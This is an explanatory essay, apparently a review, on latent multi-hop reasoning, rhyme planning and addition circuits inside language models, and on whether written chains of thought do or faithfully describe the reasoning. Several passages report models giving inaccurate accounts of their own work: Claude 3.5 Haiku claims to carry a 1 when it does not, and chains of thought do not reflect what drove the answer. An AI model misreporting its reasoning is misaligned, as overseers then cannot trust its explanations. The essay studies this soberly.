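A chatbot can name the capital of the state containing Dallas without writing anything else first. A person would probably think of Texas before Austin. The model might take the same two steps inside a single forward pass, and researchers call such unwritten steps latent reasoning. Alternatively, it might produce the answer directly because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur near each other in text. We would expect direct answers in most cases if models mostly retrieve and recombine, but at least some answers should depend on an intermediate step if training builds computations.

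### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes a network hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a replacement model to approximate what the neurons do with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the final output, and drew the result as a graph. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

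In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals, and these and the Texas features together promoted "Austin". The graph also included a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut and a two-step route at the same time.

The graph describes only the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then asked the same question about Oakland, identified the features for California, and substituted them for the Texas features while the model processed the Dallas question. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a direct association between the words can't explain this answer.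 Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, which suggests that some things can fill the position held by "Texas" more easily than others, much as Smolensky would have expected.

This is good evidence that the model can take two steps, but weak evidence about how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model also differs from the original, and each graph represents the differences as error terms that nobody can interpret. Their method at first took the model's attention patterns as given, so it couldn't explain why an attention head drew on one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to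 cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

According to Neuronpedia, a website for research on how models work internally, other groups have since applied circuit tracing to small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that Gemma 2 2B's circuits for two-step questions look similar to Claude's.

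Later work at Anthropic used a different technique to find a small, changing set of internal states that represent words Claude is using in its processing but has not written. The researchers call this set the J-space. Once "France" is active in it, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A model that relied on direct associations would need a separate association for every combination of cue and question. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions. Most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

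### How often the second step works

Studies of larger sets of questions found that older models often failed to take the second step. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave three Llama 2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. To test the first step, they changed the song, for example to "Thriller", and checked whether the model's internal state represented Stevie Wonder's name more strongly with the original prompt than with the changed one. It did about 70% of the time. To test the second, they changed the internal state to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder, and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the prompt named him directly. It did about 60% of the time.

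These figures are less impressive than they look, because each test checks only whether a number went up, which would happen half the time by chance. Both tests succeeded for about 40% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Results varied a lot between types of question. For up to 23% of the types, the evidence for latent reasoning appeared in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second.

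Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offer an explanation for the failures. They used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and left out any that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped this one if the model also gave "Yoko Ono" as the spouse of "Imagine". To find where each step happened, they copied the model's internal states into a separate prompt that made the model describe what those states represented. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 27 on average, and the final answer at layer 31.

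Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that models got wrong even though they could answer each half separately. The intermediate answer was still readable in 41% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model, but in most models it appeared in a somewhat later layer. They suspected that too few suitable layers then remained to look up the second fact. So they copied an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which in effect gave it extra layers. This corrected up to 66% of the failures, though that figure is an upper limit because they counted a failure as corrected if any choice of layers worked. The result fits what Wang and colleagues found in small transformers, where the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step.

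How a model learned the facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Hopping Too Late* used facts from pretraining, whereas *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught models invented facts by fine-tuning. Models that failed to combine two invented facts could sometimes combine an invented fact with an ordinary one, so tests that use only invented facts may underestimate models' ability.

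Ordinary pretraining seems to produce this ability late. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens. All of them gave a person's birth year almost perfectly when the question took one step. When they had to identify another person first, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and most models did little better than guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the advantage even for the best models.

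The leading models are much larger and do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that combine two unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Probably no one had written this connection down before, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. The models had to answer immediately, with no chain of thought.

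| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

In answer to one three-step question, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals Pushkin's age at death. The model had to make three connections: Pushkin to 37, 37 to Nebraska, and Nebraska to goldenrod. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so he counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without this showing in the response, which would have inflated its scores.

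The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 also depend on filler that Greenblatt added after each question, the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information about the answer. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. The extra tokens give the model more positions in which to compute, but they don't add layers, so they can't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. Claude Opus 4's score also rose from 31% to 52% on a set of better-known facts. The direct associations that the retrieval view expects would help little on questions like these, though each step may still be the retrieval of a stored fact.

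### Planning a rhyme

A model might also choose a later word in a sentence before writing the earlier ones. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for calling this planning. First, an internal state must represent the later word and cause the model to write it, which they call forward planning. Second, the same state must cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one, which they call backward planning. Reading the later word from the internal states with a probe is not enough, because a model that had learned to write 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning.

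Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line. They had expected the model to improvise the line and pick a rhyme only at the end. The "rabbit" features also made the model more likely to write "like" partway through the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

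Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for words that the model had not planned. When they inserted "green" after a line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may sometimes improvise, or the method may have missed some plans.

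Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in open models from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They began with a shorter plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" where "an" was correct, doing so more than 80% of the time. In that model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In a similar task, smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

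When writing couplets, the largest Qwen3 model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, but mostly without backward planning. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end made the model retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features there, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words had. Features for a specific upcoming word did appear in a few couplets, usually when the rhyme needed a short phrase such as "in the night".

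Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at the end of a new first line to steer the model towards the first rhyme. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also tested for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had led up to it to some extent.

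The results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues compared the models with chance, which is an easier standard, and they also found weaker planning in small models. In most models, their intervention worked only when applied to the last word of the first line. Changing the internal state there may only change which word the model rhymes with when it later produces the rhyme.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities by testing the line break on its own. They trained probes on couplets completed by Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and found that the largest model in each family had information about the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the internal state at one position with the state from a prompt whose first line ended on a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took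 the new rhyme when they replaced the state in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models had it there too, at least at the larger sizes, but still took the rhyme from the last word. A researcher using only a probe would have concluded that all three model families plan the rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads moved most of the rhyme information to the line break. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large for that to matter. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

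The same distinction limits what we can learn from *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Yan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B write sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and used the models' internal states to predict later guesses. Predictions far ahead were poor, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence grew, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Yan and colleagues think that a model's first plan relies on general expectations because a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to it, and that the model settles on a better plan as its own text accumulates.

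In a second experiment, the models continued a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged about −2. When it continued a list of its own earlier numbers instead, its first number averaged 9.4. The early bias is real, but Yan and colleagues never intervened on the internal states, so they can't show that it came from a plan. The rising predictability in the height experiment may also have a simpler explanation. The models always chose the most probable token, and if the sequences became repetitive, the later guesses would be easy to predict, as in 0, 2, 4, 6.

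### Adding 36 and 59

Intermediate steps are easier to recognise in addition because researchers know what the right intermediate results would be. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits 36 + 59 between two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, using features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate of 92 is close enough to select 95 over 85. The model never carries a 1, although it says it does when asked to explain its answer.

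The last-digit path works like a small memorised table. It needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 needs 10,000. The model also uses these entries outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a list of references, when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volumes appeared around 1960, so the year should end in 5, and the model wrote 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, it wrote 1998. The model therefore uses the same lookup whatever the numbers represent, which makes the lookup content-independent in Shea's sense.

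The model can also use a sum without writing it. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9", as they would in a simple addition. But other features detected that the sum still had to be multiplied, and the model used the 9 to reach 27.

Other researchers describe addition in language models differently. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) attribute arithmetic to many small heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report trigonometric methods, similar to the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition. These accounts may be compatible. On a circle with ten equal divisions, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 36 lies at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after removing a full turn, the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle gives the same information as the table of last digits, and a heuristic such as "the sum is near 92"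 can supply the tens digit.

The method seems to be both an algorithm and a set of patterns. Each feature responds to a kind of number, as a pattern matcher would, but the paths combine in a fixed way and give the right answer without a stored entry for 36 + 59. Unlike carrying, the method needs a rough estimate that is within 5 of the right answer, however large the numbers are. An error of 1% in the estimate doesn't change the answer to 36 + 59, but for 347 + 268 it could turn 615 into an estimate of 609, and the method would then give 605, the nearest number ending in 5. If a model relied on these two paths alone, we would expect it to do worse on longer numbers when it answers immediately, and its wrong answers would often be off by a multiple of ten.

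## Whether written chains of thought do the reasoning

A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take without writing, but it can write as many tokens as its developers allow. A reasoning model may write thousands before it answers, and much of that text reads like a person thinking aloud. The text could improve the answer without being necessary, if other tokens would have helped as much. It could also be necessary without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. People often cite evidence that the text is helpful, necessary or accurate as if it settled all three questions, and they also disagree about what counts as reasoning.

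### What counts as reasoning

The most demanding definitions of reasoning concern how thinkers regard their own reasons. The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014 that people infer a conclusion only if they take the premises to justify it. On this definition, someone who infers from a wet pavement that it has rained must in some sense regard the wet pavement as a reason to think so. Some accounts also require beliefs, aims or awareness of one's own thinking. As Millière and Buckner point out, a model without beliefs can't reason by these standards, whatever its chain of thought contains. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject such definitions for excluding animals and much of what people work out unconsciously.

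Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) describe a less demanding kind of inference, "bare inferential transitions", in which a content-independent procedure applies a truth-preserving logical rule to representations with sentence-like parts. It is unclear whether the network that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of variables qualifies, because nobody has established that its internal states have such parts. Buckner (2019) drops the requirement for sentence-like parts and allows reasoning with mental maps and rules of thumb. To meet this minimal standard, a language model must use procedures that respond to the structure of a problem and generalise, rather than memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Wu and colleagues' network appears to meet it.

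In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that the usual definitions of reasoning, as thinking about something logically and systematically, don't fit transformers. Højer describes a language model as a Markov process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state, here the text in the context window. Writing a chain of thought just applies the same function repeatedly to a growing text. In this description, logic could appear only as two kinds of regularity. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should change the model's predictions by at most a small amount ε, and the model should give a conclusion permitted by a rule of logic a probability of at least 1 − δ. Training enforces neither, so Højer attributes any consistency to regularities in the data and prefers the word "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

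The formal description is correct but too broad. Any computer with a finite memory moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, including one that runs a program for proving theorems. A model can also learn a procedure that training didn't guarantee, as Nanda and colleagues' network did when it learned to add on circles. People also fail Højer's first condition, since they answer differently when a problem is about stew instead of coffee. The quantities ε and δ are more useful than the conclusion, because they let researchers measure logical consistency as a matter of degree.

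Højer has a stronger objection, which is that researchers began to say "reasoning" because of the format of the output. Quanta Magazine recalls a similar warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott in 1976. He said that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needed to be shown, and should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone is convinced that it understands. Experiments can't settle whether models meet the most demanding definitions of reasoning, but they can test whether the text contributes to a procedure that meets the minimal one.

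### Tracking a shuffled order

Written steps could help a model with some problems, such as working out where five cards in a row end up after a list of swaps.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

The order matters. If the swap of positions 3 and 4 came first, the cards would end as E D A C B. Tracking a coin that someone keeps turning over is easier, because only the number of turns matters and a network can count them all at once.

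A network doesn't have to do the swaps one by one, because two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, whatever order the cards started in. It could combine many pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 4 swaps takes 2 such rounds, and a list of 1,000 takes 10. Each doubling of the list adds a round, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so at some length it runs out of them unless a quicker method exists.

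Computer scientists describe this by grouping problems into classes. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The parts of these circuits can take majority votes, and the circuits can grow no faster than some power of the input length. In NC¹, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does when a circuit combines swaps in pairs. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The five-card problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, so a TC⁰ method for solving it would give a TC⁰ method for every other problem in NC¹.

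A chain of thought avoids the difficulty. If the model writes the new order after every swap, each step requires only the last order and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so the model has only 1,200 cases to handle, however long the list of swaps is. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what such steps allow in general for an input of length n.

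| Tokens written before the answer | What an idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the order of the cards |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

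A logarithmic number of steps is only about 20 for an input of a million tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no reasoning problem where so few would help. About n² steps are enough to determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.

Their proof has each written token stand for one step of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The difficulty is that a model can add to its text but not erase anything. To find out what is on a given part of the tape, it has to look back for the last step at which the machine wrote there. That means comparing counts made at different points in the text, and attention naturally produces averages instead of counts. A count of 3 appears as 3/6 = 0.5 at the sixth token and as 3/12 = 0.25 at the twelfth. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by combining the average x/i with 1/i,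 where i is the position in the text, and scaling the result to a length of 1:

φ(x/i, 1/i) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The position i cancels out, so a count of 3 gives the same vector at every position. The dot product of two of these vectors is 1 if the counts are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

For counts of 3 and 4 the product is 0.997, which shows how idealised the construction is. It needs attention that picks out the best match exactly, and numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises another proof, which shows that written steps also add power when the precision is fixed. Both proofs show what a model could do with suitable weights, but not that training finds those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal also think that the longest chains would usually take too much computation to be practical.

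Still, the card example shows that written steps can do more than help a model recall information, the role suggested by Kambhampati's comparison with mumbling. The text itself stores the order of the cards, which the model may not have enough layers to work out again.

### Which limits are proved

Merrill and Sabharwal place transformers in classes of problems, but they don't prove that those classes differ. Most specialists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but no proof is known. If the two classes are the same, some fixed number of layers would be enough to solve the card problem at any length, and written steps would be unnecessary in principle. Even the claim that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time, is an assumption.

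Assumptions of this kind should be re-examined after October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had derived many other results from this hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI also showed that month that random choices add no power to computations restricted to logarithmic memory, the limit in the second row of the table. This result makes two classes equal but doesn't separate any.

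In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about circuits that only add and multiply. It means that such circuits can't compute the permanent, a function of a square table of numbers, without growing faster than any power of the table's size. But Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that ordinary circuits, which work with true and false, may be much more powerful, so the proof doesn't separate the ordinary complexity classes. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), also from November, still states that the limit on tracking five shuffled items holds unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

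Another limit depends on P versus NP, the best-known question in the field. Chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P. If P ≠ NP, no such chain can reliably solve tasks like finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, when the size of the group grows with the network. The question was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. It had been 97% before the October refutation, after which he lowered it to 95%. But this limit would apply to every conventional computer program, so it can't make language models worse than other systems.

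In practice, the limit on immediate answers may also matter less than what a transformer learns in training. A theorem about what transformers can do is a poor guide to what a particular one has learned. *The Lagrangian Brain* reports on transformers with two and six layers that tried to track five shuffled items. They were exactly right on at most 14.4% of sequences of length 40, even though they had trained on sequences that long. Combining 40 shuffles in pairs takes only six rounds, so the six-layer network may have had enough layers for a correct method that it didn't learn. On easier problems like coin-turning, where a fixed number of layers is known to be enough, transformers got almost no sequences right beyond the length they had trained on. An older type of network that updates a single running state stayed exact.

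### When the words don't matter

Hardly anyone doubts that chains of thought improve answers. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is often sceptical about AI, told Quanta Magazine, "It works. It improves things." She added that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model, and that some of it can be removed without harm.

In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman at New York University showed that transformers can sometimes do without the words in a chain of thought. They trained small transformers to use rows of dots instead on tasks such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The dots carry no information about the list, but each gives the network another position at which to compute, so it can check different combinations in parallel. Greenblatt's filler numbers, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on two-step questions, presumably work in a similar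 way. The small transformers needed special training to use the dots.

Dots can't do everything that words can. Like Greenblatt's filler numbers, they add positions but no layers. A calculation with more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore carry intermediate results forward through the choice of written tokens, which is impossible if every token is a dot. Dots would help with searching a list in parallel, but on the standard assumption they would not be enough for following a long list of card swaps.

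The written tokens also don't have to make sense to a reader. One token chosen from 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, while recording one of 120 card orders takes only 6.9. A model could in principle write "walrus" for one order and "Tuesday" for another, and still track the cards perfectly. It might therefore need a chain of thought that reads as nonsense, or make no use of one that reads sensibly. The only way to tell is to change the text and see whether the answer changes.

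In 2025, Kambhampati's group trained a model on a formal reasoning task with its solution steps written out, and then replaced the correct steps in the training examples with wrong or irrelevant ones. The model did no worse, and Millière and Buckner report that in some cases models trained on invalid or nonsensical steps even did better. The steps are unlikely to have served as a private code, because steps taken from an unrelated problem contain nothing useful about the current one. More likely, the model did most of the computation in its internal states, and perhaps the extra positions helped as dots do. This is good evidence that a model can learn to produce reasoning-like text that its answers don't depend on. But it comes from a model trained for one task, and it can't show that the same holds for problems that need more successive steps than the model has layers.

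In a test closer to ordinary use, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps in leading open reasoning models' chains of thought had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. According to Quanta Magazine, removing half of the steps barely affected accuracy.

The remaining 40% to 70% of steps did have more than a minimal effect, though, which is evidence that much of the text matters. Some of the steps that seemed to have little effect may also duplicate others. If a chain states an intermediate result and later confirms it, deleting either statement may change nothing, while deleting both would ruin the answer. People's written working contains such repetition too, and an examiner could cross out many lines of a good solution without losing the argument. The findings refute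 the idea that every written step is part of the calculation, but they are compatible with the model needing some of the steps.

### Whether the text is a truthful report

Millière and Buckner point out that a model's answer may depend on its written chain of thought only slightly, or in ways the words don't express. Checking the chain for a mistake may therefore be less reliable than checking a long sum on paper, where you can usually find the mistake because each written result went into the next line.

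Training on checked answers rewards the tokens that come before a correct answer, whether or not they describe how the model found it. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted such training encourages truthful chains of thought. Even a model that Kambhampati's group trained only on valid steps sometimes wrote invalid ones on the way to a correct solution.

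A model can also write correct steps and then a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic over pattern* describes an example from Zhao and colleagues (2025), in which a Google Gemini model was asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The model wrote that 1776 is a leap year because it is divisible by 4 and isn't a century year. In the next sentence, it concluded that the country was founded in a normal year. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly when The Decoder tried the question on them.

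Kambhampati doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving the solution, because for a system trained to predict text this is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". That is plausible for the leap year, where a model might know the answer from its training text, but much less plausible for a long list of card swaps. A blind guess at the final order is right once in 120 tries, while each written step is an easy lookup. We should expect chains of thought to be most closely tied to the answer when it is hard to reach without them.

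This suggests a way to test a particular chain. If a model is using its written record of the cards, replacing "C E A D B" with a different order halfway through should change the final answer to match. If the answer stays the same, the model either didn't use the record or detected the change and corrected it. A matching change would show that the model used that line, but not that the chain mentions everything that influenced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described the carrying method when explaining an addition it had done a different way. It gave that explanation after the answer, when no further calculation depended on it.

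Outsiders can't run such tests on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about the model that solved the unit distance problem, he said that the company had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it. In fact, OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. A summary can't show whether the original text described how the model found the proof.

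How much this matters depends on the use. Mitchell compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is useful even though nobody knows which statistical associations it relies on. A mathematician can likewise check a proof without knowing where it came from. But when nobody can check the answer, a reader may trust it because the steps look sound, so it matters a great deal whether the model relied on them.

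### When chains of thought break down

A chain of thought that applies a general procedure should keep working when a problem becomes longer or slightly unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this by training a small model from scratch on simple operations on letters. One operation moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and another rotates the letters of a word, so that APPLE becomes EAPPL. The model wrote out its steps, and the researchers then changed the operation, the length of the word or the format of the question.

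It failed quickly under all three changes. For example, after training on four-letter words, it added or removed letters when given words of three or five letters, to make them four letters long. Adding meaningless tokens before the word also disrupted it. Zhao and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" and concluded that language models are "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

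The experiment supports this conclusion for the model they trained. Its training data contained only four-letter words and no evidence that length can vary, so it unsurprisingly learned a procedure for four letters. Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers had a similar weakness. Large models, by contrast, train on problems of many lengths and formats, and the newest ones solve most planning problems even when every name is a random string. The small models show that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general procedure, but finding out whether a large model has learned one requires testing that model.

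In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested large reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river-crossing puzzle with rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers reported "complete accuracy collapse" in the models beyond a certain puzzle size.

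The size at which the models failed differed greatly between puzzles. One model nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs of people, which takes 11. So the number of moves can't fully explain the failures. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and larger river crossings are much rarer in print, so the retrieval view would predict this difference. Kambhampati takes the collapse as a sign of what he calls the inference horizon.

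Critics replied that flaws in the tests caused some of the failures. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, a full answer needs more than 300,000 tokens, which was beyond the models' output limits. A model that knew the method but stopped early, or gave a program instead of a list of moves, would count as failing. Some of the river-crossing problems were also impossible to solve, because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three. These are serious flaws in the tests on large puzzles, but they don't explain why a model failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs.

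A sudden collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disc. A model that uses the right method and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of problems with 8 discs, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. On a graph, these scores would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same. However, a short program makes no mistakes on a puzzle of any size that a computer has time to solve. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory got similar results to Apple's, says that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whatever we call it.

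In a study also from Linzen's university, models had to follow the rules of a formal grammar. As the problems became more complex, reasoning models often wrote fewer steps, according to The Decoder. Merrill and Sabharwal's theory implies that they should write more, because deciding whether a text fits a given grammar is one of the problems that needs a long chain. A model that writes too little may fail at a problem it could have solved with more tokens.

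Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem and that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but he gave no new scores. Apple's puzzles included stacking blocks, and in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the block-stacking (Blocksworld) problems, the largest of which had hundreds of blocks. At least on that puzzle, the newest models can solve problems far larger than those on which the models of early 2025 failed. Much of what Apple found was therefore probably a limit of particular models, though we can't tell from these results whether the newer ones apply a method reliably or simply fail at larger sizes.

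### What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models differ from their predecessors mainly because they are trained on checked answers, and researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in its 2025 report on R1 that reasoning emerges spontaneously from the training. Højer doubts that "reasoning" is the right word for the result. A more concrete dispute is whether a base model could already do the same things, only less often.

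Researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University argued in 2025 that it could. As The Decoder summarises their findings, this kind of training made models more accurate on the first attempt, but it reinforced familiar approaches without adding new ones and made the attempts less varied. Their comparison, by Yue and colleagues, gave the models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

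1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves one problem 2% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model has an 87% chance of solving the first at least once and a 63% chance of solving the second, while the trained model is almost certain to solve the first and never solves the second. The base model then has the higher average, 75% against 50%. A pattern like this suggests that training has concentrated the model's attempts on approaches it already had.

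Kharlapenko and colleagues' study of disguised planning puzzles supports the same conclusion, since the base model behind QwQ-32B already adapted to the new names much as the reasoning model did. A more general reason to expect such results is that training can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one.

But a base model can seem more capable than it is if it gets many attempts. If the answer to a competition problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone who guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of being right at least once, without understanding the problem. To show that a base model already had the ability, researchers would have to check the working as well as the answer.

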